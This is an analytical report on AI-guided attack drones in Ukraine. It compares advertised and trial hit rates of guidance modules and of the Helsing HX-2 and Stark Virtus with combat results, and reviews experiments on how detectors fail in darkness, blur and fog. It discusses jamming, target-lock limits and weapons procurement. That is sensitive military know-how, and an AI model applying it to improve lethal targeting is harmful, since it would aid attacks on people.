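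Typhoon, the drone unit of a Ukrainian National Guard commander with the call sign Michael, tested a target lock "a couple of times" with inconclusive results. It could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background, and finding targets was especially hard in summer, presumably because of the leaves. Developers were advertising an 80% hit rate, which Michael thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach.

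Michael's objection rests on how the module compares with human pilots. If a good pilot already hits 80% of the time, a module with the same rate adds nothing for that pilot, though it could help a beginner a great deal. Michael's 80% is well above the 30% to 50% that the official gave for most units, but it describes the best pilots with the best equipment. A couple of tests are too few to show whether the module's hit rate was 40% or 80%. Michael still saw a use for the module against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

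### From 10–20% to 70–80%

The best-known claim of success is the CSIS study's finding that automatic guidance had raised the hit rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews with members of the Ukrainian military and with companies, not from a count of launches and hits. Several of these sources agreed on the figures, but agreement among people who work together and read the same reports is weaker evidence than separate counts would be, and the companies had products to sell.

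The study describes the improvement as three to four times, but its figures allow for a larger one. A rise from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, and a rise from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight. The study also states that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine drones per hit would mean a hit rate of 11% to 13%, near the bottom of the range for ordinary drones.

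How much a module improves the success rate depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeeded 10% to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reached 30% to 50%. A rate of 70% to 80% with modules is only about twice that of the highly skilled pilots. The study doesn't specify who flew the drones with modules. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, had told Reuters the previous autumn that the army was using AI systems selectively, in special operations. If the most capable crews received most of the modules, some of the improvement came from their skill.

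The modules were also rare. CSIS could identify about 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, or half a percent. Bondar cautioned that the real number might be much higher, and NORDA's deliveries suggest that it was.

A hit in these figures doesn't always mean a destroyed target. Operators expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so it would probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak spot. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an April 2025 attack by two Bumblebees, AI-guided drones from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, on an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and was covered in protective structures. Both drones hit, but the vehicle kept driving after the first strike and stopped only after the second.

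In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side had yet used AI drones on a large scale. The manufacturer it quoted on camera ranges called the technology "raw" and its performance on short-range drones mediocre, although final guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. A Ukrainian company commander said that the army was concentrating on drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect and which lets a person steer all the way to the target without relying on the software.

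The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The institute described how widely the two armies used AI, while CSIS's figure of 70% to 80% described how well a small number of drones worked. CSIS also considered full autonomy out of reach, and the institute cited CSIS when it discussed scale. They do disagree about quality, since drones that hit 70% to 80% of the time hardly seem mediocre. The manufacturer may have been judging every drone that took off with a module, including those that never got close enough to use it.

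### Ten out of ten, then about half

TFL-1 comes closest to allowing a real comparison between tests and combat. A front-line unit bought a first batch after a demonstration, and all of its first ten launches hit, including some against targets in "radio shadow", where terrain blocks the signal. The unit ordered 30 more. The 412th Nemesis brigade, which fights between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske, bought 100 modules. One of its pilots, call sign Jazz, said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Velhan and the trade site UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* both give these results, but they appear to draw on the same reporting.

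The samples are small, so ten hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 69%, and ten out of 20 with anything from 27% to 73%. But if the true rate had been the same in both settings, the chance that none of the ten misses would fall among the trial launches would be about 1 in 160. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, assuming that Jazz's "roughly half" means about ten.

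It is much less certain that the module itself did worse. Different units flew the drones, perhaps against different kinds of target, and The Fourth Law may have changed the software in between. It is also unclear whether the ten trial launches took place on a range or at the front, who compiled the results, and whether either count includes drones that crashed before the pilot could lock on to a target.

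A test by NORDA shows how easy such trials can be. On a summer afternoon in 2025, a company pilot repeatedly locked a drone on to a black SUV driving along fields in western Ukraine. The driver kept changing direction for half an hour, but the drone caught up every time. A New York Times reporter who watched noted that the car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no power lines or branches in the way. In a war, the software might have to follow one vehicle through traffic or past a row of parked cars.

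The pilot also took back control just before impact to spare the car, so the test left out the last few metres, when the target grows fastest in the image. Taking over required a working radio link, so a pilot could not do the same for a drone that lost its lock in a jammed area.

When NPR visited The Fourth Law's test site in 2026, the target was again a single car, this time an old one on a dirt road. The company tests its drones there every day, so it must have many results by now, but even hundreds of successes against a car on a dirt road would not predict the hit rate against a truck under trees.

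### Where the figures come from

The hit rates differ partly because different kinds of people supplied them.

| Source of the figure | Drones | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official, 2024 | Piloted, most units | 30–50% |
| Official, 2024 | Piloted, new pilots | As low as 10% |
| Official, 2024 | AI-guided | Around 80%, as a forecast |
| Makers, 2024 | AI-guided | 80% |
| Front-line operators, 2025 | Piloted, most missions | 10–15% |
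| Front-line operators, 2025 | Piloted, highly skilled | 30–50% |
| Military and company interviewees, 2025 | AI-guided | 70–80% |
| Unit or maker, 2025 | TFL-1 in trials | 10 of 10 |
| Combat unit, 2025 | TFL-1 in combat | About half of 20 |

Every figure of 70% or more for AI-guided drones is a forecast, a trial result, or an estimate that manufacturers contributed to. The lowest figure for drones with a module is the only count from a combat unit. The table has no figures from independent analysts because they assessed whether the technology was mature or widespread and did not count launches and hits themselves.

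Soldiers' opinions are mixed. Mex said of a strike on an apparent tank 20 km away that, without the guidance, "we simply could not hit it". In the occupied village of Borysivka, jamming stopped two ordinary drones, but a Bumblebee then hit the building where the crew suspected a Russian drone team was working. Nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt anyone. However, a captain in the same brigade (Khartia) and other technicians who worked with AI-guided weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

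These opinions are compatible if soldiers use the modules where piloted drones can't succeed. A lock that is less accurate than a good pilot with a working radio is still better than a pilot whose radio doesn't work. The combat hit rates for the two kinds of drone may therefore not be comparable, because crews may be saving the modules for their hardest targets.

The data for a better comparison probably exist. Khartia's commander said that the brigade collects "a lot of statistics and data", and several pilots said that the Bumblebee's developers logged and analysed its combat flights, The New York Times reported. Neither the brigade nor the developers have published a hit rate, perhaps because Russia would find it useful.

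### How a module can help and still fall short of its trial score

A module can be a great improvement and still disappoint because it helps with only part of the flight from launch to impact. A piloted FPV drone needs its radio link all the way to the target, while a drone with a module needs it only until the pilot has locked on. The module therefore helps most when the jamming is close to the target. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from 400 metres can fly through that zone on its own.

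Other jammers cover much larger areas. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep the link after launch. The pilot has to see a target before locking on to it, so the module can't help if the drone loses its link before then.

The following example uses invented rates. The lock works equally well in both combat settings.

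| | Trial with module | Jammer near target, piloted | Jammer near target, with module | Jammers along the front, piloted | Jammers along the front, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone launches properly | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Link lasts until the target is in view | 100% | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Pilot finds the target | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Final approach ends in a hit | 95% | 20% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
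| Hits per 100 attempts | 95 | 15 | 55 | 23 | 24 |

With the jammer near the target, the module raises the number of hits from 15 to 55, still 40 fewer than in the trial. If the lock had worked as well in combat as in the trial, 69 drones would have hit, so the lock's weaker performance accounts for only 14 of those 40. With jammers along the front, the module adds only one or two hits per 100 attempts. Units might therefore reasonably call the same module revolutionary if they face portable jammers and useless if they face jammers along the front.

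Some modules partly help with the second kind of jamming. VGI-9, one of the most widely used, can hold the drone's height, speed and direction so that it crosses a jammed area instead of crashing. The pilot can retake control on the other side if the link returns.

The Nemesis brigade's ten hits from 20 drones could fit several of these patterns. If seven drones broke down or lost their link before the pilot could lock on, the lock succeeded for ten of the other 13, or 77% of the time. If all 20 locked on, it succeeded only 50% of the time. In the first case, the module's developers could gain about as much from a better radio as from better tracking, but in the second they would have to improve the tracking.

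The module is probably worth buying even if its hit rate is only 50%. TFL-1 costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. If ordinary drones hit 15% of the time, each hit costs as much as 6.7 drones on average. If the module raises the hit rate to 50% and the price by 10%, each hit costs as much as 2.2 ordinary drones. The army would break even at a hit rate of 16.5%, which helps explain why it keeps buying modules that may not perform as well in the field as they did in trials.

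### The spread of AI guidance in 2026

By 2026 the complaint that these drones were too rare to matter was out of date. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025, and dozens of units were using The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10 drone with TFL-1 by October 2026. Axe (2026) gives the most optimistic assessment in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, arguing that automatic final guidance has largely solved the problem of jamming. Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served on an FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and describes his disillusionment in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Axe thinks Jajcay was right at the time.

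The largest combat figure is for the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. Ukraine used over 10,000 of them in three months, about 110 a day, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance, a defence source told Janes (2026). The Hornet can also select its own target rather than only follow a marked object, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. On another new drone, the Kolibri, which uses TFL-1, a person still finds the target and commits to the strike, as DroneXL (2026) stresses.

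An army would be unlikely to keep launching 110 drones a day if the results were poor, so the number is indirect evidence that the Hornet works. The hit rate could still be low, because Ukraine might accept 30% if the drones are cheap enough and the trucks they destroy are hard to replace. The videos that units post are not a reliable way to estimate the rate, because they mostly show hits.

Accounts from users have also become more favourable. A speaker in Martyshchenko's 2026 report for Radio Svoboda says that the software can put a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. In 2025 the manufacturer had said that FPV cameras could recognise nothing at half that distance. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, draws on one unit's experience to describe a long-range strike in which the radio link kept breaking up but the lock held until the drone dived on the vehicle.

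The only new figure for effectiveness is promotional. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* claims that the Lupynis-10 flies two to four times as many successful missions as a standard drone and costs about 10% more. A crew that hits 15% of the time would then hit 30% to 60% of the time, a range that includes the Nemesis brigade's result. The claim can't apply to the best pilots, because a pilot who already hits 50% of the time would need a perfect score just to double that rate.

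Part of the improvement may come from choosing targets that make field conditions more like those in the trials. Since spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI guidance have attacked Russian supply convoys far behind the front. A truck on an open road is close to what the companies use in their trials, and it is also what Michael recommended in 2024. Jammers may also be sparser that far from the front, though Russia can move them. The same software could still struggle with a gun under trees near the front.

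## The Helsing HX-2 on test ranges and at the front

The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, probably has the clearest public pair of test and combat results of any AI-guided weapon. In October 2025 it reportedly hit its target in all 17 launches on a German army range. At the front in Ukraine late that year, it succeeded in 5 of 14 deployments. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Helsing's recognition software may not be the cause either, because the drones in Ukraine reportedly lacked some or all of it.

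### How the HX-2 attacks

Helsing unveiled the HX-2 in December 2024. The drone weighs 12 kg and, according to the company, can fly up to 100 km at up to 220 km/h. An operator gives it the target's coordinates and a description, such as "main battle tank". Co-founder Niklas Köhler told journalists at a briefing that the drone flies to the area, finds the target by itself and attacks once the operator has confirmed the choice (UAS Vision, *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*).

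A moving target is harder to find. At top speed, the drone needs about eight minutes to fly 30 km, and in that time a truck driving at 50 km/h can get almost 7 km from the reported coordinates.

Köhler considered the last three seconds decisive, because the drone is diving fast, the wind near the ground is different and there is no time to correct a mistake. He estimated that it takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights to prepare the software for varied conditions. Helsing had used up about 30 drones a week for roughly two years and fed the results into a simulator, where it could run many more flights. Köhler said the drone will still miss if a vehicle's crew fires smoke grenades, because it can't see the vehicle move.

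### Near-perfect results on the ranges

*Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, by Kohanets and Frolova, attributes the figure of 17 hits in 17 launches to a secret German trial at Munster. The number of launches is less certain than the number of hits. The Financial Times had two sources for the 17 hits, but Harici's retelling of that report, *‘A disaster for Stark’* (2025), doesn't give the number of attempts. The drones carried no live warheads, so a hit meant only that the drone struck its target.

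The same month, the HX-2 made five successful attacks during Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, but the number of attempts is again not public. The soldiers worked in 35-degree heat and torrential rain, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* reports that they flew the drones for 18 days without direct support from the developer, although that account came from a Helsing employee working alongside them. In a January statement, Helsing (2026) claimed hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

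A later trial produced a slightly lower figure. In Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, 17 HX-2 drones scored 15 hits and two near-misses, according to an Axios report summarised in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said soldiers had found that the drone could track targets and fly under jamming. He also said Helsing had come "in force" with its hardware and software engineers, whom an ordinary unit would not have with it.

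Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" for another three-week trial, in Portugal in autumn 2026, but did not give the number of strikes. A company representative told Rozouvan that the trial included moving targets and complete jamming of satellite navigation (*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, 2026). Those conditions are harder than a stationary target and a clear signal, but jamming satellite navigation is not the same as jamming the radio link to the operator.

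### Five successes in 14 deployments

The combat figure comes from a Ukrainian document that reached the German defence ministry, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. POLITICO saw the ministry's information and reported the same result in an article that ECCI reprinted as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026).

Bloomberg obtained a ministry presentation from November 2025 that covered frontline tests of the HX-2 by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Just 25% of the drones were able to launch, Kyiv Post reported. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. Nobody has published how many drones the regiment tried to launch.

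The 25% launch rate and the 5 hits in 14 deployments probably describe different flights. It is unclear whether the 14 deployments include failed launches. If they do, no more than 25% could have hit, but 5 of 14 is 36%. If they don't, the regiment would have needed about 56 drones to get 14 into the air, which doesn't fit well with Helsing's statement to POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number had been deployed at the front. If the launch rate and the hit rate did apply one after the other, only about 9% of the drones would have reached their targets.

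### What chance can explain

For 17 hits in 17 launches, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the hit rate *p* at which a perfect score would have only a 2.5% chance:

*p*¹⁷ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.80

The upper end is 100%. For 5 hits in 14, the ends are 13% and 65%. A true rate of 13% would give a 2.5% chance of five or more hits, and a true rate of 65% would give a 2.5% chance of five or fewer.

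| HX-2 result | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Munster, 2025: 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Ukraine, 2025: 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| Lithuania, 2026: 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% |

The intervals for Munster and Ukraine don't overlap. If the hit rate had been the same in both places, the chance that all nine misses in the 31 flights would fall among the 14 in Ukraine would be

C(14, 9) / C(31, 9) = 2,002 / 20,160,075 ≈ 1 in 10,000

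where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flights out of *n*. Even if there had been three more launches at Munster that missed and that nobody reported, a gap at least this large would have had a chance of only about 1 in 220. Comparing Ukraine with the 15 of 17 in Lithuania gives about 1 in 290.

The true combat hit rate remains very uncertain. At 13%, the army would need nearly eight drones per hit, and at 65% about one and a half. The perfect score at Munster doesn't rule out a hit rate below 95%, since doing so at the same confidence level would have taken 72 hits in a row. The claim of 100% in Portugal can't be assessed without a count, because three hits out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and 100 out of 100 only with rates above 96%. The intervals also account only for chance, not for differences between the range and the front.

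### How much of the gap was recognition?

According to the German data reported by POLITICO, most of the failures in Ukraine were due to technical problems, not Russian countermeasures. These problems included unstable video transmission, limits in target acquisition and rigid sensor systems. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* explains that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly dangerously close to a target to identify it, and lost drones doing so. A better camera might solve this recognition problem without any change to the software.

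There is no public count of how many of the nine failures each problem caused. If target acquisition caused three of them, for example, fixing it completely would have raised successes from five to eight out of 14 (57%), still far below the result at Munster.

Sources also disagree about jamming. Defence24 blames it for the low hit rate. Three people told Bloomberg that it had cut the link between drones and operators, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). POLITICO's account gives it a minor role. The accounts could be describing the same flights, because a pilot whose picture breaks up may not know whether the cause is a Russian jammer or a faulty transmitter.

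The most important question is what software the drones were running. The HX-2 was supposed to use AI for terminal guidance, guidance on the way to the target, and visual target acquisition. Kyiv Post reports that, according to the ministry's presentation, the drones lacked the components for all three. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports only that some of the functions were missing.

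If terminal guidance was missing, a person had to steer the drone until impact, which would explain why unstable video hurt performance so much. The five successes would then show how well people could fly the HX-2 over a poor link, and almost nothing about Helsing's recognition software. The drones on the ranges presumably had the software, so the trials and the combat deployments would have tested different products.

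IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist research group, quotes a breakdown of failures from one Ukrainian unit that *Die Welt* published. About 40% of the unit's missions ended in hits or near-hits. Almost a fifth of its drones crashed at launch or disappeared in flight because of jamming or defects, and about 15% fell to Russian fire or failed because of faulty target tracking. That leaves about a quarter without a stated cause. Faulty tracking therefore caused at most 15% of the missions to fail, or 40% if it also caused every unexplained loss. It isn't clear whether the unit was flying the HX-2, its predecessor the HF-1, or both.

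A Ukrainian document quoted in the same newspaper lists dozens of other faults, including a defective rudder and drones unfit to fly. When Helsing employees later accompanied the unit to the front, several drones crashed straight after leaving the catapult. A soldier named Jura said the developers had called the experience a "cold shower".

### Helsing's reply

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation Bloomberg had seen and rejected many of the findings, including the high failure rate at launch. A spokeswoman for the German defence ministry said the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document. The lack of approval makes the 25% figure less authoritative, although it may still be accurate.

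Helsing told POLITICO that too few drones had flown at the front for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat were not unusual. It had also told Bloomberg that it was confident the test results would translate into high hit rates on the battlefield, even under jamming. Fourteen deployments are indeed too few to distinguish a hit rate of 25% from one of 50%, but they are enough to show that the rate in those conditions was not close to 100%. Even if the true rate had been 80%, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been less than one in 2,000.

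Helsing also called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", but did not publish it. If the sample is too small to support criticism, it does not support this assessment either.

Helsing also said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for frontline use. Bloomberg had reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. Both may be true, since a unit can want a drone that its government has not decided to order.

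German defence officials and company representatives also argued that the combat data came from an earlier configuration, according to Defence24. Helsing would not discuss differences between the versions it supplies to different armies, citing confidentiality. The argument is plausible, but if they are right, the range results don't show how the version in Ukraine should have performed.

### The HX-2 at the front in 2026

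In 2026 a reporter for the German broadcaster DW joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. The crew had picked a day with good weather, but the drone's motor failed to start on the catapult. The drone took off on the second attempt, after trouble connecting to the ground station. Then the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew abandoned the mission. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and attributed the success to better weather (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

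The crew scored one hit in two missions, at least three attempted launches, or a single attack, depending on what counts as an attempt.

By this time the HX-2 in Ukraine could find targets by itself, according to the crew's commander, call sign Black. It still couldn't detect whether a target had already been destroyed, a weakness that Project Maven's algorithms also had in 2022. This would make no difference on a range with one intact tank, but on a road lined with wrecks the drone may flag one burnt-out truck after another, and the operator has to reject them over a video link that may be poor.

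Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had still not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting the drone to changing Russian jamming. At the end of April, DW asked the company for the current hit rate but received no reply.

The HF-1, a simpler drone that Helsing built with a Ukrainian company, offers some reason to expect the HX-2 to improve. Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply 4,000 HF-1s. By November 2025 it had delivered about half, and some 40% of those were still in storage, according to the ministry's presentation. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit DW visited, said that the HF-1 had also done badly at first but that the manufacturer had responded to feedback. It had since hit more than 50% of its targets in the Pokrovsk area. No test figure for the HF-1 is public, so it is unclear whether it initially did worse at the front than in testing.

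Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade later reported a much better result for the HX-2. They said about 80% of the drones they launched hit their targets and blamed the other 20% on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal losses, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. The 80% figure seems to count failed launches as misses. But the soldiers' account would also mean that every drone that launched properly and kept its signal hit its target, with no tracking errors and none shot down. That seems implausible, so they may have been giving a rough impression. They were speaking to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-owned outlet, and gave no count.

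A true rate of 80% lies outside the interval for the 14 deployments in 2025, so if the soldiers' estimate is roughly right, the drone, the crews or the conditions must have improved. The three AI functions may explain part of the change, because once an operator had locked on to the target, this version took over the attack and could finish it without a radio link.

In October 2026 a defence industry source told Rozouvan that demand for the HX-2 was growing, and that some units praised it for hitting targets near Donetsk that other drones couldn't reach because Russia was jamming the Starlink satellite network. The source also said Ukraine had flown thousands of missions with it since October 2025. If the soldiers' 80% came from 2,000 recorded missions, the 95% confidence interval would be only about two percentage points either way. Helsing's argument that there is too little data therefore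 probably no longer holds, but the company has still not published a combat hit rate.

### Stark's Virtus

The Virtus, a rival drone from the Berlin company Stark, failed in testing first. In October 2025 it missed its target in both attempts in Kenya and both at Munster, according to Harici's retelling of the Financial Times report. One drone crashed into a wood and another's battery caught fire. Stark did not let soldiers operate the drones in Kenya.

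Stark replied that its drones had crashed "hundreds of times" because that was how it developed them. A spokesperson said that the trials were experimental and that the company had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya (Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). The Kenya missions are consistent with the four misses if most of the flights in Kenya did not include a strike.

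Kohanets and Frolova reported that by 8 December, about six weeks after the reports of these misses, Germany's top military officer, General Carsten Breuer, had put the hit probability of the HX-2 and the Virtus at more than 90%. The four misses are compatible with a true hit rate of up to 60%. At a rate of 90%, the chance of four misses in a row would be 1 in 10,000. If Breuer's figure applied to the Virtus on its own, either Stark had greatly improved the drone in those weeks or the new trials were easier. The army's video showed an attack on a truck-sized target.

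Breuer may also have combined the two drones' results. Combining their results from the October trials at Munster gives 17 hits in 19 attempts, or 89%, even though the Virtus never hit. A few more hits by either drone would have pushed the total above 90%. Breuer didn't say how many attempts either drone made, so his figure can't show how reliable the Virtus was.

### How Germany weighed the two sets of results

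Janes reported that the German army had ordered both drones for testing in April 2025 and planned to use the results to decide on larger purchases. Breuer considered a rate above 90% good enough to begin buying. The Ukrainian data became public in January 2026, a few weeks before parliament had to decide.

The first contract for the HX-2 covered 4,350 drones, with training equipment and accessories, for about €268 million. At the hit rate from Ukraine, those drones would strike about 1,550 targets. Two officials told POLITICO that the defence ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account, but the ministry did not explain how. Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported that parliament's defence specialists saw no risk to the purchase. Tobias Pflüger, who wrote the IMI article, argued that neither drone was ready for mass production. He also complained that the debate about whether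 the drones worked had displaced the one about whether Germany should have them.

Parliament's budget committee approved first orders worth €540 million from the two companies in February (*Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026)). It capped each company's contract at €1 billion for the time being because new countermeasures could make the drones obsolete within months, junge Welt reported. Defence24 adds that the contracts included strict performance targets. These safeguards make sense because test and combat results differ so much, but the targets' value depends on where the army measures performance, since one that Helsing can meet at Munster would not protect Germany from the problems Ukraine had.

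In November 2026 both drones passed live-fire trials. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the hit rates, and that the trials concentrated on the final approach and the warhead's effect. The trials were therefore not designed to expose the launch failures and broken video links reported from Ukraine. The army plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with the drones in 2027.

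## Experiments that change one condition at a time

When the US military took Project Maven's algorithms from Afghanistan to the Philippines, both the vegetation and the objects changed, so nobody can tell which lowered the success rate. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing one condition at a time. In recent experiments, near-darkness and very low contrast in thermal images made detectors useless, while camouflage or a new region lowered their scores by about a third. Retraining usually recovered only part of the loss.

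Researchers usually take labelled pictures, add fog or blur by computer, and run the same detector on both versions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) explains that the original labels remain valid because the objects have not moved. Any difference in the score must then come from the added fog or blur.

Many of these studies report average precision. Testers lower the detector's threshold step by step, plot precision against the detection rate, and take the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 100. The measure covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show how a system performs at the single threshold it uses in the field.

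### Darkness, dust and blur

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that search drone pictures for missing people. They applied nine artificial disturbances at three strengths and kept the threshold they had chosen on clear images, as a rescue team would have to. The table shows how many people one detector, YOLOv11, found at the strongest setting in pictures of actors playing lost or injured people.

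| Disturbance | People found |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Rain | 86% |
| Glare from water | 67% |
| Motion blur | 48% |
| Smoke | 39% |
| Dust | 6% |
| Low light | 0% |

Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the pictures by almost the same amount, but the detector found nearly seven times as many people in smoke as in dust. A simple measurement of contrast would therefore not have predicted the loss in detections.

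The low-light setting left 4.5% of the original light, about as much as at a dim dusk. Two detectors with quite different designs also found nobody. Under milder disturbances, the remaining boxes were mostly still on the people, so the main failure was missing people entirely. An operator would see no detections and no sign that anything was wrong.

Retraining on moderately dark pictures raised YOLOv11's detection rate at the darkest setting from zero to 19%, and the other two detectors reached 12% and 6%. In 300 real night pictures, however, YOLOv11 found only 4 of 759 people after retraining, up from 2 before. Those pictures showed lit city streets, so darkness was not the only difference from the training data. Retraining also lowered one detector's performance by more than three percentage points in 17 of the 24 other disturbed conditions.

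The effect of blur depended on its size relative to the target. In a second set of pictures, taken from higher up, YOLOv11 found only 0.3% of people under the strongest motion blur, compared with 48% in the first set. That blur was 100 pixels long in the second set and 16 in the first, though most people were roughly similar in pixel size. A manufacturer's result for blur may therefore not apply to a different camera.

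### Thermal images

Thermal cameras work in the dark, but detectors that use them have their own weaknesses. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) further trained Faster R-CNN, a detector trained on ordinary colour photographs, on thermal pictures of pedestrians. They then added disturbances at the strongest setting. The table gives the average precision.

| | Before thermal training | After thermal training | Blend of both |
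|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 71.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 84.5 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 66.0 |
| Very low contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

Thermal training raised the score on undisturbed pictures by more than 20 points but made the detector worse in all three difficult conditions. A buyer who compared only the undisturbed scores would have chosen the version that did worse in fog and snow.

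The blend averages the two versions' weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. It needs no extra training and recovered most of the loss in fog and snow, so the pictures must still have contained enough information to find most of the people. When the original version counted for 80% of the average, the low-contrast score rose to 50.6 and the score on undisturbed pictures was 93.9.

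Low contrast is a realistic military problem that also affected the infrared systems of the 1980s. The simulated fog and snow are less realistic because the team used effects designed for ordinary photographs, and real fog may look quite different in a thermal image.

### A threshold set in clear conditions

Suppose a detector's threshold is 0.26, and in a clear picture a person scores 0.6 and a post scores 0.1. Blur might lower the person's score to 0.2, so the detector would no longer report them. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would make the detector report the person again, but it would also report any post or shadow that scores 0.16.

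Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, built software that tries to choose the threshold for each picture. First they ran a small person detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on pictures with 17 kinds of artificial disturbance and measured its detection rate, precision and false alarms at every threshold. Then they trained a second network to estimate those curves from the detector's internal response to a single unlabelled picture. The software picks the threshold with the highest estimated F1, a score that combines precision and the detection rate:

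F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

They tested it on 1,650 photographs, each in a clear version and 51 disturbed ones.

| | Threshold set on clear pictures | Threshold chosen for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Precision | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| False alarms per 1,000 pictures | 148 | 327 |
| Average F1 across conditions | 0.641 | 0.660 |

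These figures imply about 2.3 people per picture, so in 1,000 pictures the software found roughly 125 more people and raised about 180 more false alarms. A rescue team would probably accept that. But if the 1,000 pictures contained only one person, and empty pictures produced as many false alarms, the team would get the same 180 extra false alarms and its chance of finding that person would rise by only about 5 percentage points. The best threshold depends on how often pictures contain people as well as on the weather, and this software was trained on pictures selected because they contained people.

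In fog, adapting the threshold made the result slightly worse. The best threshold was 0.277, almost the same as the 0.272 for clear pictures, but the software set it to 0.220 on average. At that lower threshold it found more people, but it also produced enough extra false alarms to reduce F1 from 0.810 to 0.806. The loss is tiny, but it shows that lowering the threshold is not always the right response to a degraded picture.

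In the study by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, strong glare from water lowered Faster R-CNN's detection rate from 88% to 63% and raised its false alarms from 33 to 655 in 862 pictures. A lower detection threshold could have recovered some of the missed people, but it would have added even more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues found that F1 fell from 0.862 on clear pictures to an average of 0.628 on disturbed ones. Choosing the best threshold for each disturbance would have raised the average only to 0.650, recovering about a tenth of the loss. The rest arose because the detector no longer separated people from other things as well, which a change of threshold can't fix.

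### Camera height and angle

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that standard detectors scored 30% to 50% lower on two aerial datasets than on ground-level ones, but the aerial pictures also came from different places and cameras. *CrossVL* (2026) compared ground and aerial views within one dataset and found a smaller gap of 8.6 points in average precision. A different training method reduced the gap to 6.7 points.

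*TDBench* (2025) varied only the camera height in simulated scenes, from 5 to 150 metres. It tested general-purpose AI models that answer questions about pictures, rather than specialised detectors. Accuracy generally fell with height, but it peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 for cars, and 15 for trucks and buses.

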